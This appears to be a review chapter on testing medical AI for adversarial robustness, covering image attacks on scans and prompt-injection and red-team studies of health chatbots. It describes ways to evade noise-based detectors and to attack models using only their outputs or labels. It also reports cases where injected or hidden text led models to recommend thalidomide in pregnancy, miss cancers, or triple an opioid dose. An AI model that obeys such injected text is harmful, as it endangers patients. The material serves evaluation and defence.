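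Pal and colleagues argue that tests based only on pixel changes may understate clinically relevant vulnerabilities. The general point is sound, and Carlini and colleagues had already warned that a model which withstands small pixel changes may still fail against more realistic ones. The numerical comparison is weaker evidence because the pixel attacks seem to have performed badly. PGD lowered the AUC of a second atelectasis classifier only from 0.76 to 0.75, a smaller drop than one-step FGSM caused. Yet Finlayson and colleagues had reduced the AUC of a network from the same family to zero. Pal and colleagues' methods section gives no budget or number of steps for the pixel attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few steps, a bad step size and the wrong loss among the common reasons a model looks more robust than it is.

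### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The risk score can also show how gradient masking hides a weakness. Suppose the score rounded each feature to the nearest whole number before calculating the risk. A tiny change to a feature would usually have no effect, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. FGSM would then leave the record unchanged, and the score would pass the test. But an attacker could still lower the risk sharply by moving a feature from 0.51 to 0.49, which would change its rounded value from 1 to 0.

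*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in networks that round their numbers to save memory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three causes: operations such as rounding that break the gradient, random changes that make it noisy, and long chains of calculation that make it vanish or explode. Attackers can get around each of these, for example by calculating the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the rounding, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

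Testers can look for warning signs of gradient masking. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong one is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. Another is that FGSM beats PGD. This happened on some of Pal and colleagues' classifiers, but they had not yet added a defence, and weak attack settings are a likelier explanation than masking. A model that shows no warning signs may still not be robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that a popular list of five signs misses some cases of masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that no single procedure yet covers every kind of model.

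The standard remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one "very limited utility". *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts two results that support this view. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors of altered inputs, and Athalye and colleagues then found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on faulty gradients.

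Researchers responded by testing their own defences adaptively, but often not very well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used existing techniques to break all 13 defences mentioned earlier, even though nearly all had already undergone some adaptive testing. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A good result against AutoAttack is therefore a reasonable minimum for a clinical model, but a model with an unusual defence also needs an attack designed for it.

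### A detector that nobody attacked adaptively

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector for altered radiology images adds faint random noise to each incoming image and measures how much the model's prediction changes. Noise barely affects the prediction for a genuine image, but it can disrupt a calculated alteration and shift the prediction back towards the correct diagnosis. A large change therefore suggests tampering.

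The researchers tested the detector with three networks on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, using four standard attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. The 99.8% in the paper's abstract is the best result from 36 combinations of attack, network and dataset. The averages leave out images that the model misclassified before any attack and attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. Leaving out failed attacks is defensible, since they do little harm. When the researchers included both groups for one network on the chest X-rays, detection fell to 86.1%.

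False alarms could be a problem even if the detector works as reported. If attackers altered one image in 10,000, a hospital would get about 300 false alarms for each attack it caught.

The more serious weakness is that none of the four attacks was designed to evade the detector. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength of their method, but they describe no attempt to craft one. They argue that it is difficult to create an alteration that survives noise. Their attacks also stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which left each image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise is most likely to restore the original diagnosis.

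A tester who knew about the detector would continue past that point until the wrong diagnosis scored well above any other. They would also average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, so that the alteration still worked when noise was added. Tramèr and colleagues describe a third approach that defeated many detectors. It alters the image so that the network's internal calculations resemble those for a genuine image of another category. Two of the 13 defences they broke were detectors that also relied on how a model responds to noise.

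None of this proves that an adaptive attack would beat the radiology detector. *Attack as Defense* (2021) presents a different detector and identifies the same weakness, that high-confidence alterations might get past it. But those alterations also required larger changes to the image, which another detector might catch. An attacker limited to faint changes might be unable to make them. Until someone tests an adaptive attack on the radiology detector, the 94.8% applies only to attackers who don't know that the detector exists.

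Other researchers do run such tests on their own work. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) evaluates a defence against two adaptive attacks. One averages out randomness, and the other looks for patterns in the defence. The paper's main result is the one for whichever attack did more damage. Two attacks may still be too few, but readers can see what the researchers tried.

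Ma and colleagues' best detectors had an AUC above 98% against every attack they tried, because the alterations produced unusual internal values in the network. They did not try an attack that keeps those values normal, which is the same gap as in the radiology study. They suggest that future attacks might keep them normal, and Liu cites a later method by Yao and colleagues that aims to do this.

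### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up under adaptive attack. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the average loss on the training data. In adversarial training, the developer reduces the worst loss within the budget:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ max *L*(*f*_θ(*x*′), *y*) ].

The developer creates new altered inputs against the current version of the model at each training step. The result depends on the quality of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that some defences that combined adversarial training with another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

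The gains in the medical studies were modest. Pal and colleagues retrained a classifier of many chest diseases, with altered images making up 75% of the added training mix. The original classifier had an AUC of 0.80 on clean images. Retraining raised its AUC from 0.50 to 0.60 under PGD, and from 0.44 to 0.54 under the diffusion attack, which is barely better than guessing. Blurring or compressing the images before classification helped even less. Pal and colleagues don't report how the retrained model performed on clean images, so we don't know whether retraining made it less accurate on them. They also don't specify whether they created new attacks against the retrained model. If they reused the old ones, the true gains were probably smaller.

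Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that adversarial training of a skin-lesion model cut the success rate of evasion attacks by 58%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 12%, and training took 1.8 times as long. They don't give the perturbation budget. They also don't give the initial success rate, so the reduction could have been from 100% to 42% or from 50% to 21%. Their methods section describes a poisoning attack but no evasion attack. They also combined adversarial training with compression and filtering, and say that this blocked 72% of altered inputs and reduced accuracy by only 3%. However, compression can mask gradients, and they mention no adaptive attack.

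A model trained against one kind of change may remain vulnerable to others. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when each was scored on the attack that damaged it most. Adversarial training can also affect accuracy at new hospitals and the privacy of training records, which later sections discuss.

Finlayson and colleagues point out that a hospital would have to weigh protection from attacks against additional misdiagnoses of ordinary patients. Suppose adversarial training made a model 10 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images and 50 points more accurate on altered ones, roughly as it did for the photograph classifier in the previous section. If all errors were equally bad, the training would do more good than harm only if attackers had altered more than one image in six. Few hospitals would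 expect anywhere near that many, although a deliberate error could do more harm than an accidental one if the attacker chose the patient.

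## Black-box tests for wrong predictions

Testers who can't see a model's parameters can calculate damaging input changes on a similar model, estimate them from the target's answers, or prepare one pattern and add it to every image. This section covers images and patient records, because attacks on chatbots involve trying different wordings and need different tests.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines success for attacks that use confidence scores. The tester starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, then limits the size of the change and the number of queries. The attack succeeds if it finds a wrong prediction within both limits, and fails if the queries run out first. A failed attack therefore doesn't show whether the model would withstand larger changes or more queries.

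### Transfer from a surrogate model

A surrogate is a model that the tester controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. The tester trains or downloads one that does the same task, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and submits the altered images to the target. Many of these images also cause wrong predictions in the target.

A transfer attack doesn't need query access, so patients and outside criminals could attempt one, although Chang and colleagues list query access as a requirement for black-box evasion. An attacker with query access can build a better surrogate by training it on the labels that the target returns. Liu recounts an experiment by Papernot and colleagues in which the target misclassified over 84% of the altered inputs made this way.

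Transfer works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories. If two models' boundaries are closer to each other than to a typical image, a change that pushes the image across one boundary will often push it across the other.

### How similar does the surrogate have to be?

Bortsova and colleagues ran the main medical study of transfer, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes in microscope images. They varied the surrogate's architecture, its training images, and whether it started from random weights or had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

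They limited each pixel change to about 2.5 steps on a 255-step scale, the largest change that still looked subtle to them on all three kinds of image. As a control, they shuffled the same changes randomly across each image, which lowered the AUC by at most 0.01. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over two architectures and two attacks (PGD and FGSM). The target and surrogate had the same kind of starting point in every row.

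| Starting point | Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No attack | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Same | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | Same | Different | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Random | Same | Different, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Random | Different | Same | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | Different | Different | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
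| Random | Different | Different, half as many | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Pre-trained | No attack | | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained | Same | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained | Different | Same | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Pre-training made the retinal model more accurate on ordinary images and far easier to attack. With a matched surrogate, its AUC fell to zero, meaning it ranked every diseased eye below every healthy one. The chest model showed the same pattern less strongly. On the lymph-node images, pre-training did not improve accuracy and made the attack weaker. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that benefit from pre-training keep more of what they learned from ImageNet, and so resemble each other more. That is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

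The surrogate and target also have to be initialized the same way. When the target was a pre-trained retinal model and the surrogate was randomly initialized, the AUC fell only to 0.80.

The attack was weaker when the surrogate and target were trained on different images, even when both sets were the same size and came from the same collection. With the same architecture and a random start, the target's AUC under attack rose from 0.41 to 0.67 on the lymph-node images. A real attacker might have images from another country and another make of scanner, so transfer could be weaker still. Earlier medical studies trained the surrogate on the target's training data, which probably made outside attackers look more dangerous than they are.

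In another experiment, the researchers trained the target models on only a tenth of the images and the surrogates on a larger, separate set. When the surrogate and target shared an architecture, the attack cut the pre-trained retinal model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13, but the randomly initialized model's only from 0.61 to 0.60. This small drop isn't good evidence of robustness, because that model was not much better than guessing before the attack.

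FGSM did more damage than PGD on the retinal photographs, lowering the AUC to 0.44 compared with 0.56 for PGD at the chosen limit. This would be a warning sign of gradient masking in a white-box test, but it can happen in a transfer test because PGD fits its changes closely to the surrogate, including quirks that the target doesn't share. A tester should therefore try both FGSM and PGD.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers consider custom architectures, private data and random initial weights, and disclose less about a system's design while still disclosing how they evaluated it. They recommend these measures only in addition to other defences, and only where performance doesn't drop significantly. Random initial weights lowered the retinal model's AUC on ordinary patients from 0.94 to 0.86, which is a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that may never happen.

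### Chest X-rays under both kinds of access

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray models. Only five studies tested anything other than white-box attacks, and each of the 16 used only one chest X-ray dataset. One of the first, by Taghanaki and colleagues, tested white-box and black-box attacks on two networks that separated normal from diseased X-rays. Both networks were vulnerable, and gradient-based attacks succeeded every time.

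Ghamizi and colleagues tested seven models on three datasets and found that the conclusions could change when the attacker had only the target's dataset or no knowledge. They also point out that an X-ray can show several diseases at once, so testers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Confusing two diseases that need the same treatment does less harm than missing one.

A newer comparison is much larger but harder to trust. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran 3,500 combinations of attack, surrogate, target, budget and dataset. On chest X-rays, they report that attacks on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, succeeded 79.6% of the time with white-box access and 52.8% by transfer. They report 100% success in both cases for vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with each other.

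However, the study used networks pre-trained on ImageNet without training them further on the medical images. The networks may therefore have been wrong most of the time before any attack. The study reports no accuracy for unaltered images and counts every wrong answer after an attack as a success. A model that guessed at random among the nine tissue types in one of the datasets would have an "attack success rate" of 89% without any attack.

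This would also explain why the success rate of attacks transferred between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% when the budget rose 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues conclude that the size of a change does little to predict whether it will succeed. But in Bortsova and colleagues' tests, where the models had learned their tasks, larger budgets usually did more damage.

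### Estimating the gradient from scores

Testers who can see the target's confidence scores don't need a surrogate, because they can estimate the gradient directly. The simplest method raises one feature by a small step *h*, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [*L*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *L*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)] / 2*h*,

where *e*ᵢ changes only feature *i*. The tester repeats this for every feature, which takes two queries each.

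For example, the small risk score in the previous section had four features and gave one patient a risk of 0.71. With *h* = 0.1, raising the first feature gives a risk of 0.735 and lowering it gives 0.686, so the estimated slope is about 0.25, close to the true value. Eight queries give the direction for all four features. The tester then uses a ninth query to confirm that moving each feature by 0.3 in the harmful direction cuts the risk to 0.47. This is the same change that the white-box attack found, but the tester did not need the model's weights.

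The same method takes 301,056 queries to estimate the gradient once for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 features. Twenty steps of PGD would take about six million queries.

Practical methods give up some precision to save queries:

- The tester can move pixels in blocks. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the image has 588 features, and an estimate takes 1,176 queries. The attack can then make only blocky changes.
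- The tester can change all the pixels at once in a random direction and average the results over many such directions. The estimate is rough, but the attack only needs a direction that makes the prediction worse.
- The tester can start from a guess about the gradient, such as that neighbouring pixels have similar effects. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) cites a method by Ilyas and colleagues that uses prior information of this kind.
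- The tester can skip the gradient altogether. In the random search that *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes, the tester tries a random change and keeps it if the score for the correct category falls. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, works this way with square patches.

A developer can hinder these methods by rounding the scores or adding noise to them, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out. If the developer rounded the risk score to the nearest 10%, both queries on the first feature would return 70% and the estimated slope would be zero. But a tester who used a step of 1 instead of 0.1 would get 90% and 40%, and could see the direction again. Testers can also average out the noise, as white-box attackers do.

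### Following the boundary with labels alone

Many services return only a label, so *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* describes label-only access as the most practical assumption. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* notes that attacks that use the model's scores are generally stronger.

Score-based attacks usually start with the patient's own image and make it worse. A label-only attack starts with an image that already gets the label the attacker wants and makes it look more like the patient's:

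1. To hide a disease, the tester picks a scan that the model labels healthy.
2. The tester blends it with the patient's scan and repeatedly halves the gap between a blend labelled healthy and one labelled diseased. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two scans.
3. From there, the tester tries small random steps along the boundary and towards the patient's scan, and keeps each step that leaves the label at "healthy".
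4. The search ends when the difference from the patient's scan fits the perturbation budget, or when the queries run out.

Each query in a decision-based attack shows only which side of the model's decision boundary an image is on, so the attack can take tens of thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical. If the tester stops early, the result may be a visible mixture of two patients' images. Such an image exceeds the perturbation budget, so the attack has failed even though the model gives the wrong label.

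### Rate limits

If a hospital's interface allowed 1,000 requests a day from each account, the full gradient estimate for a colour image would take 301 days and the blocky version just over one day. A label-only attack with 20,000 queries would take 20 days, or one day with 20 accounts. The limit would not stop a transfer attack, which can succeed with the first image submitted.

A threat model should state how many queries the attacker can send, over what period and from how many accounts, and whether the model's answers include scores. It's also worth asking the developer to lift the query limit during the test. If an attack fails at 1,000 queries but succeeds at 3,000, the hospital's protection depends on enforcing the limit.

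### One pattern for many images

The attacks so far prepare a separate change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern *v* that changes the model's prediction on most images:

*f*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for most *x*, with no pixel of *v* larger than ε.

The attacker makes a single pattern, usually with full access to a surrogate model, and can then add it to images they have never seen. They don't need to query the target model, but they do need a way to insert the pattern before the image reaches the model.

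Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) wanted to make a universal pattern without any of the target's training images. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, which Chen and Esmaeilzadeh cite, they started with random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it with high confidence as, for example, a squirrel monkey. They made ten of these artificial images for each of 1,000 categories, then trained a second network to produce patterns that changed the first network's predictions on these images. The patterns could shift each pixel by up to 10 steps out of 255.

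The test used 50,000 real photographs and six networks. A pattern changed between 61% and 92% of predictions on the network used to make it. On the other five, it changed between 43% and 75%, with an average of about 56%. Random noise of the same size changed about 10%. Testers have good reason to use several surrogate networks, because patterns made with three together changed an average of 68.5% of predictions on the remaining three, compared with 52% to 61% for patterns made with one.

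The paper supports well a narrow recommendation that anyone testing an image classifier should try a universal pattern and expect different results with and without access to the parameters. But Mopuri and colleagues used only everyday photographs. They did not test medical images, chatbots, poisoned datasets or data breaches, whereas Chen and Esmaeilzadeh's recommendation covers all kinds of generative AI in health care.

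One of the paper's results is evidence that testing doesn't prevent attacks. Mopuri and colleagues retrained a network on images altered with their patterns, which cut the patterns' success rate from 75.3% to 62.5%. They then made new patterns for the retrained network, and the success rate rose to 68.7%.

The companion paper *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) shows how much the surrogate's data can matter. It tested an earlier method that makes patterns from real images. Patterns made from one network's own training collection changed 78.5% of that network's predictions, while patterns made from another collection changed 28.2%. Saving the altered images as JPEG files at 50% quality cut the success of the paper's own patterns from 71.4% to 41.8%, though accuracy on clean images also fell from 69.7% to 64.2%.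 Testers should therefore send images through the same compression and resizing that the hospital uses.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) provided better evidence for medicine in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. They attacked seven large networks that turn microscope images into features for other programs to use. They used one network, UNI2-h, to make a pattern that, when added to an image, pushes its features away from those of the original. Making the pattern took 900 images and about 13 minutes on a single workstation.

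The pattern cut the accuracy of a tissue classifier based on UNI2-h to 12.3%. It also worked on networks not used to make it, cutting accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. On tumour images from a different collection, the pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20%.

Wang and colleagues argue that even proprietary diagnostic systems are at risk. Their results make this a reasonable worry for products built on these public networks, but they tested simple classifiers on small squares of tissue, not a commercial product or a diagnosis from a whole slide. They also allowed the attack to change pixel values by up to 20 steps out of 255, about eight times the limit that Bortsova and colleagues chose.

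### How to read a black-box pass

A model may pass a black-box test because it is robust, because the surrogate was a poor match, or because the tester ran out of queries. A poorly matched surrogate can make a vulnerable model look robust. Bortsova and colleagues attacked a randomly initialized retinal model using a surrogate with a different architecture, trained on half as many images, none of them from the target's training set. The attack lowered the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.80, whereas a matched surrogate lowered the AUC of the same kind of model to 0.44.

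Testers can check for a weak surrogate by running the same attack on another model they know is vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, the clinical model's pass is not evidence of robustness. Testers can also try several surrogates, including at least one hardened by adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 image models and found that image changes made with adversarially trained surrogates transferred to other models significantly better than those made with ordinary ones.

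Testers can check whether an attack used enough queries by plotting its success rate against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising at the query limit, the test stopped too soon. A flat curve is more reassuring, but the search may be stuck, so a second method is worth trying before anyone calls the model robust.

Readers can judge a result for themselves only if the test report includes:

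- the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, with a success rate that counts only the inputs it first classified correctly;
- each surrogate's architecture, starting point and training data, and how well the attack worked on the surrogate itself;
- whether the target returned scores or labels, how many queries the successful attacks used, and the success rate at several limits, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries;
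- the success rate at each perturbation budget, next to the result for random noise of the same size.

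## Tests that try to make health chatbots give harmful advice

In image tests, the perturbation budget limits the attacker and helps keep the correct answer the same, because a scan with slightly altered pixels still shows the same disease. Text has no comparable limit. Adding the word "not" can reverse a doctor's instruction, while adding a long paragraph about hospital parking may change nothing important. Chatbot testers have to set other limits, such as where the attacker can add text, how much they can add and how many times they can try. Testers also have to check that the added text doesn't change the correct advice.

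A chatbot also gives an attacker more options. The attacker can steer it towards a harmful answer over many turns of conversation. Many chatbots also read guidelines, web pages, patient records or the output of other software before they answer, and an attacker can plant text in any of these without using the chatbot.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and ordinary error

Prompt injection is text slipped into a language model's input that overrides what its operator or user intended. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents as text, and may follow instructions from any of them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines a direct injection as one in which the user's own prompt changes the model's behaviour. In an indirect injection, someone else plants the text in material the model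 reads. A patient who tricks a chatbot directly mostly endangers themselves, unless the chatbot can issue prescriptions or reveal other people's records. An indirect injection can harm patients who are using the chatbot normally.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, count persuasive text as injection, as well as instructions. One example is a false note in a patient's record that attributes a bad recommendation to a team of specialists. Including persuasion makes it hard to distinguish injection from ordinary influence. For example, Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases. An advertisement that was clearly labelled and not hidden from the user raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

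Chatbots also give bad advice without injected text. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* reports a study in which five chatbots answered 50 health questions each, and two experts rated nearly 20% of the answers highly problematic. The researchers worded the questions to invite misleading answers and used the free versions of the chatbots available in February 2025, so the rate for everyday questions may be lower. But if a tester injected text into similar conversations and found that 25% of the answers were harmful, most of those answers would probably have been harmful without the injection. Testers can account for this by running the same conversation without the injected text as a paired control.

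### Deciding what counts as harm

Clinicians don't always agree on whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study of health advice in Nigeria, raters agreed less about safety than about other qualities. Their agreement was between 0.44 and 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

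An attack's reported success rate can vary greatly with how harmful an answer must be to count as a success. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) graded answers from 0 to 4 by the harm they could cause. When they put unsafe recommendations in retrieved documents, Qwen-2.5-32B gave answers graded 2 or higher in 59.4% of cases, but 3 or higher in only 1.6%.

Two clinicians who graded 300 answers agreed 97.3% of the time on whether the harm reached grade 3, so that threshold seems fairly reproducible. However, a language model graded the main results, and 27% of its judgments were unusable. Lee, Jang and Choi counted these as severe harm, a cautious choice that probably makes some of the rates too high.

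### A paired test of three small models

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports a paired test on 12 clinical scenarios. In each one, the attacker wanted the chatbot to recommend an unsuitable treatment. The attacker promoted red ginseng in five scenarios, for example to a patient with cancer, and the opioid oxycodone in four, for complaints such as a headache or a cough. In the other three, the attacker promoted a dangerous drug combination; methotrexate with ginseng in pregnancy; and thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

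Every conversation had six turns: the patient's complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety, and follow-up advice. In the attacked conversations, software added text to the patient's message at turn three. For the five most dangerous scenarios, this text cited invented studies or guidelines. For the other seven, it was tailored to the patient's condition. Because the type of text always depended on the level of danger, the results can't show which type works better.

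The researchers tested three small commercial models. They ran each scenario three times per model with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The table shows how many attacked conversations included an unsafe recommendation.

| Model | Turn four | Turn six |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
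| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

At turn four, 4 of the 108 control conversations (3.7%) contained an unsafe recommendation. Another passage in the paper puts the count at one, but the difference between attacked and control conversations is very large either way. The attack, rather than ordinary error, caused nearly all of the unsafe recommendations at that turn.

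The turn-six results measure whether the chatbot still gives the bad advice after a question about safety. In the oxycodone scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked conversations still contained unsafe advice, but so did 10 of 36 controls, so the attack accounts for an increase of about 22 percentage points. For ginseng, 41 of 45 attacked conversations still contained the recommendation, while few controls did.

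Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports that the manipulated answers persisted in over 80% of cases for all three models, but the research paper gives a figure of 38.9% for Claude 3 Haiku. That model's answers were therefore much more likely to recover than those of the other two.

The paper's breakdown by level of harm also contains an error. Its table lists five extremely-high-harm scenarios, which would make 45 attacked conversations, but the text reports 33 successes out of 36 for them. It reports 42 out of 45 for the high-harm group, which has only four scenarios, so the two results look swapped. The overall figures don't depend on this breakdown, so they are safer to cite. They still come from only 12 scenarios, and three runs of the same conversation on the same model are less informative than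 three different patients would be.

### The model and the application around it

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. This time the software added hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in five of five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the control runs produced an unsafe recommendation.

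With five successes in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 48% to 100%. The results show that these models could fail in this way. Claude 3 Haiku had refused to recommend thalidomide in all three of its runs, but it faced a different attack, so the results don't show that newer models are weaker.

The attacker in this test controls code in the patient's browser, such as a malicious extension, and can alter messages before they reach the model. The attacker could probably also alter the chatbot's answers before the patient reads them. A model that resisted every injection would not protect the patient from altered answers, so the application's developer has to secure the connection and the software around the model.

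All three models recommended a notorious drug to a pregnant patient because of text in her message, and similar text could arrive in a more ordinary way, such as in a web page that she pastes into the chat. But the researchers tested the models without a hospital's filters or a clinician's review, so the result doesn't show how often a finished health service with these protections would fail.

The security company Mindgard tested the public chatbot of Doctronic, whose technology renews prescriptions in a Utah state pilot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), Mindgard manipulated the chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. MedCity News (2026) reports that the pilot handles only refills for patients already under a clinician's care, with professional oversight. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*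 (2026) adds that the state's system has some safeguards that the public chatbot lacks.

Mindgard's test therefore doesn't show that the Utah system would issue the tripled dose. The state's Department of Commerce had cited Doctronic's own finding that its recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, but agreement on ordinary cases, like held-out accuracy, can be very high in a system that fails under attack. To find out whether the Utah system would issue the dose, testers would need to attack it with its safeguards in place.

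### Hidden text in cancer images

Some chatbots can read images, so an attacker can put instructions in an image as well as in the written prompt. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four such models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The images included CT scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. The researchers added an instruction to describe the organ as healthy, placing it in the written prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. Some of the text inside the images was tiny or almost the same colour as its background, so a doctor might overlook it.

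This attack needs no gradients or surrogate model. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer with and without the injected text.

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column matters because Reka Core missed two in five cancers even without an attack. Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the change in miss rate caused by the injection, which was 51% for Reka Core and 67% for GPT-4o. By this measure GPT-4o was more vulnerable, although it missed slightly fewer cancers under attack.

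Hiding the text sometimes made the attack less effective. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers when the text was low-contrast and 69% when it was easy to see. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, hidden text was about as effective as visible text. All 18 patients had cancer, so the study can't show whether an injection could make a model report cancer in a healthy person.

### Automated red-teaming

In red-teaming, people act as attackers and deliberately search for failures. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* summarises an exercise by Chang, Farah and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT by hand and found inappropriate content in 20.1% of its medical answers. Manual tests are slow, and developers can train later models on the published questions. Automated red-teaming uses another language model as the attacker, so the attacks can change from one test to the next.

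Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. It first gives the target a medical exam question and continues only if the answer is correct. The attacker then chooses from six ways to alter the question, such as adding a distracting story, more wrong options or a physiologically impossible detail. It uses the target's reply to try again, for up to five rounds. The median model switched to a wrong answer on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The rate for o4-mini, the most robust model, was 69%.

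These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If every attempt had a 61% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be

1 − (1 − 0.61)³ ≈ 0.94.

Most of the models failed within three rounds, and the most effective single alteration succeeded 60% of the time on average. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have reported a much lower failure rate. Automated tests therefore need a stated limit on attempts, just as black-box image tests need a limit on queries.

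Many of these failures also aren't harmful advice. The most effective alteration inverted the question, for example by asking which treatment is not appropriate. A wrong answer to that suggests weak reasoning, but an attacker wouldn't gain much from it. Pan and colleagues came closer to measuring harm with 192 open-ended cases and criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer sends the patient to an emergency department. The attacker tried to make the model violate a criterion it had met at first, and succeeded 76% of the time on average against the six best models.

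The automated parts of a test need testing too. The program that Pan and colleagues used to detect invented facts judged 81.9% of 260 answers correctly, so some of the failures it reports will be mistakes. A simulated patient could also spoil a test by revealing the diagnosis. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, checked for this by sending their simulated patient 880 adversarial prompts, and it never revealed a diagnosis prematurely.

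### Models released in 2026

Newer models still fail these tests often. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false statement to each of 10,932 medical questions, always in support of a particular wrong answer. Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy without the false statements, at 83.5%, but changed 65.0% of its correct answers when they were added. GPT-5.4 changed 36.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 39.9%. All three models came out in February and March 2026.

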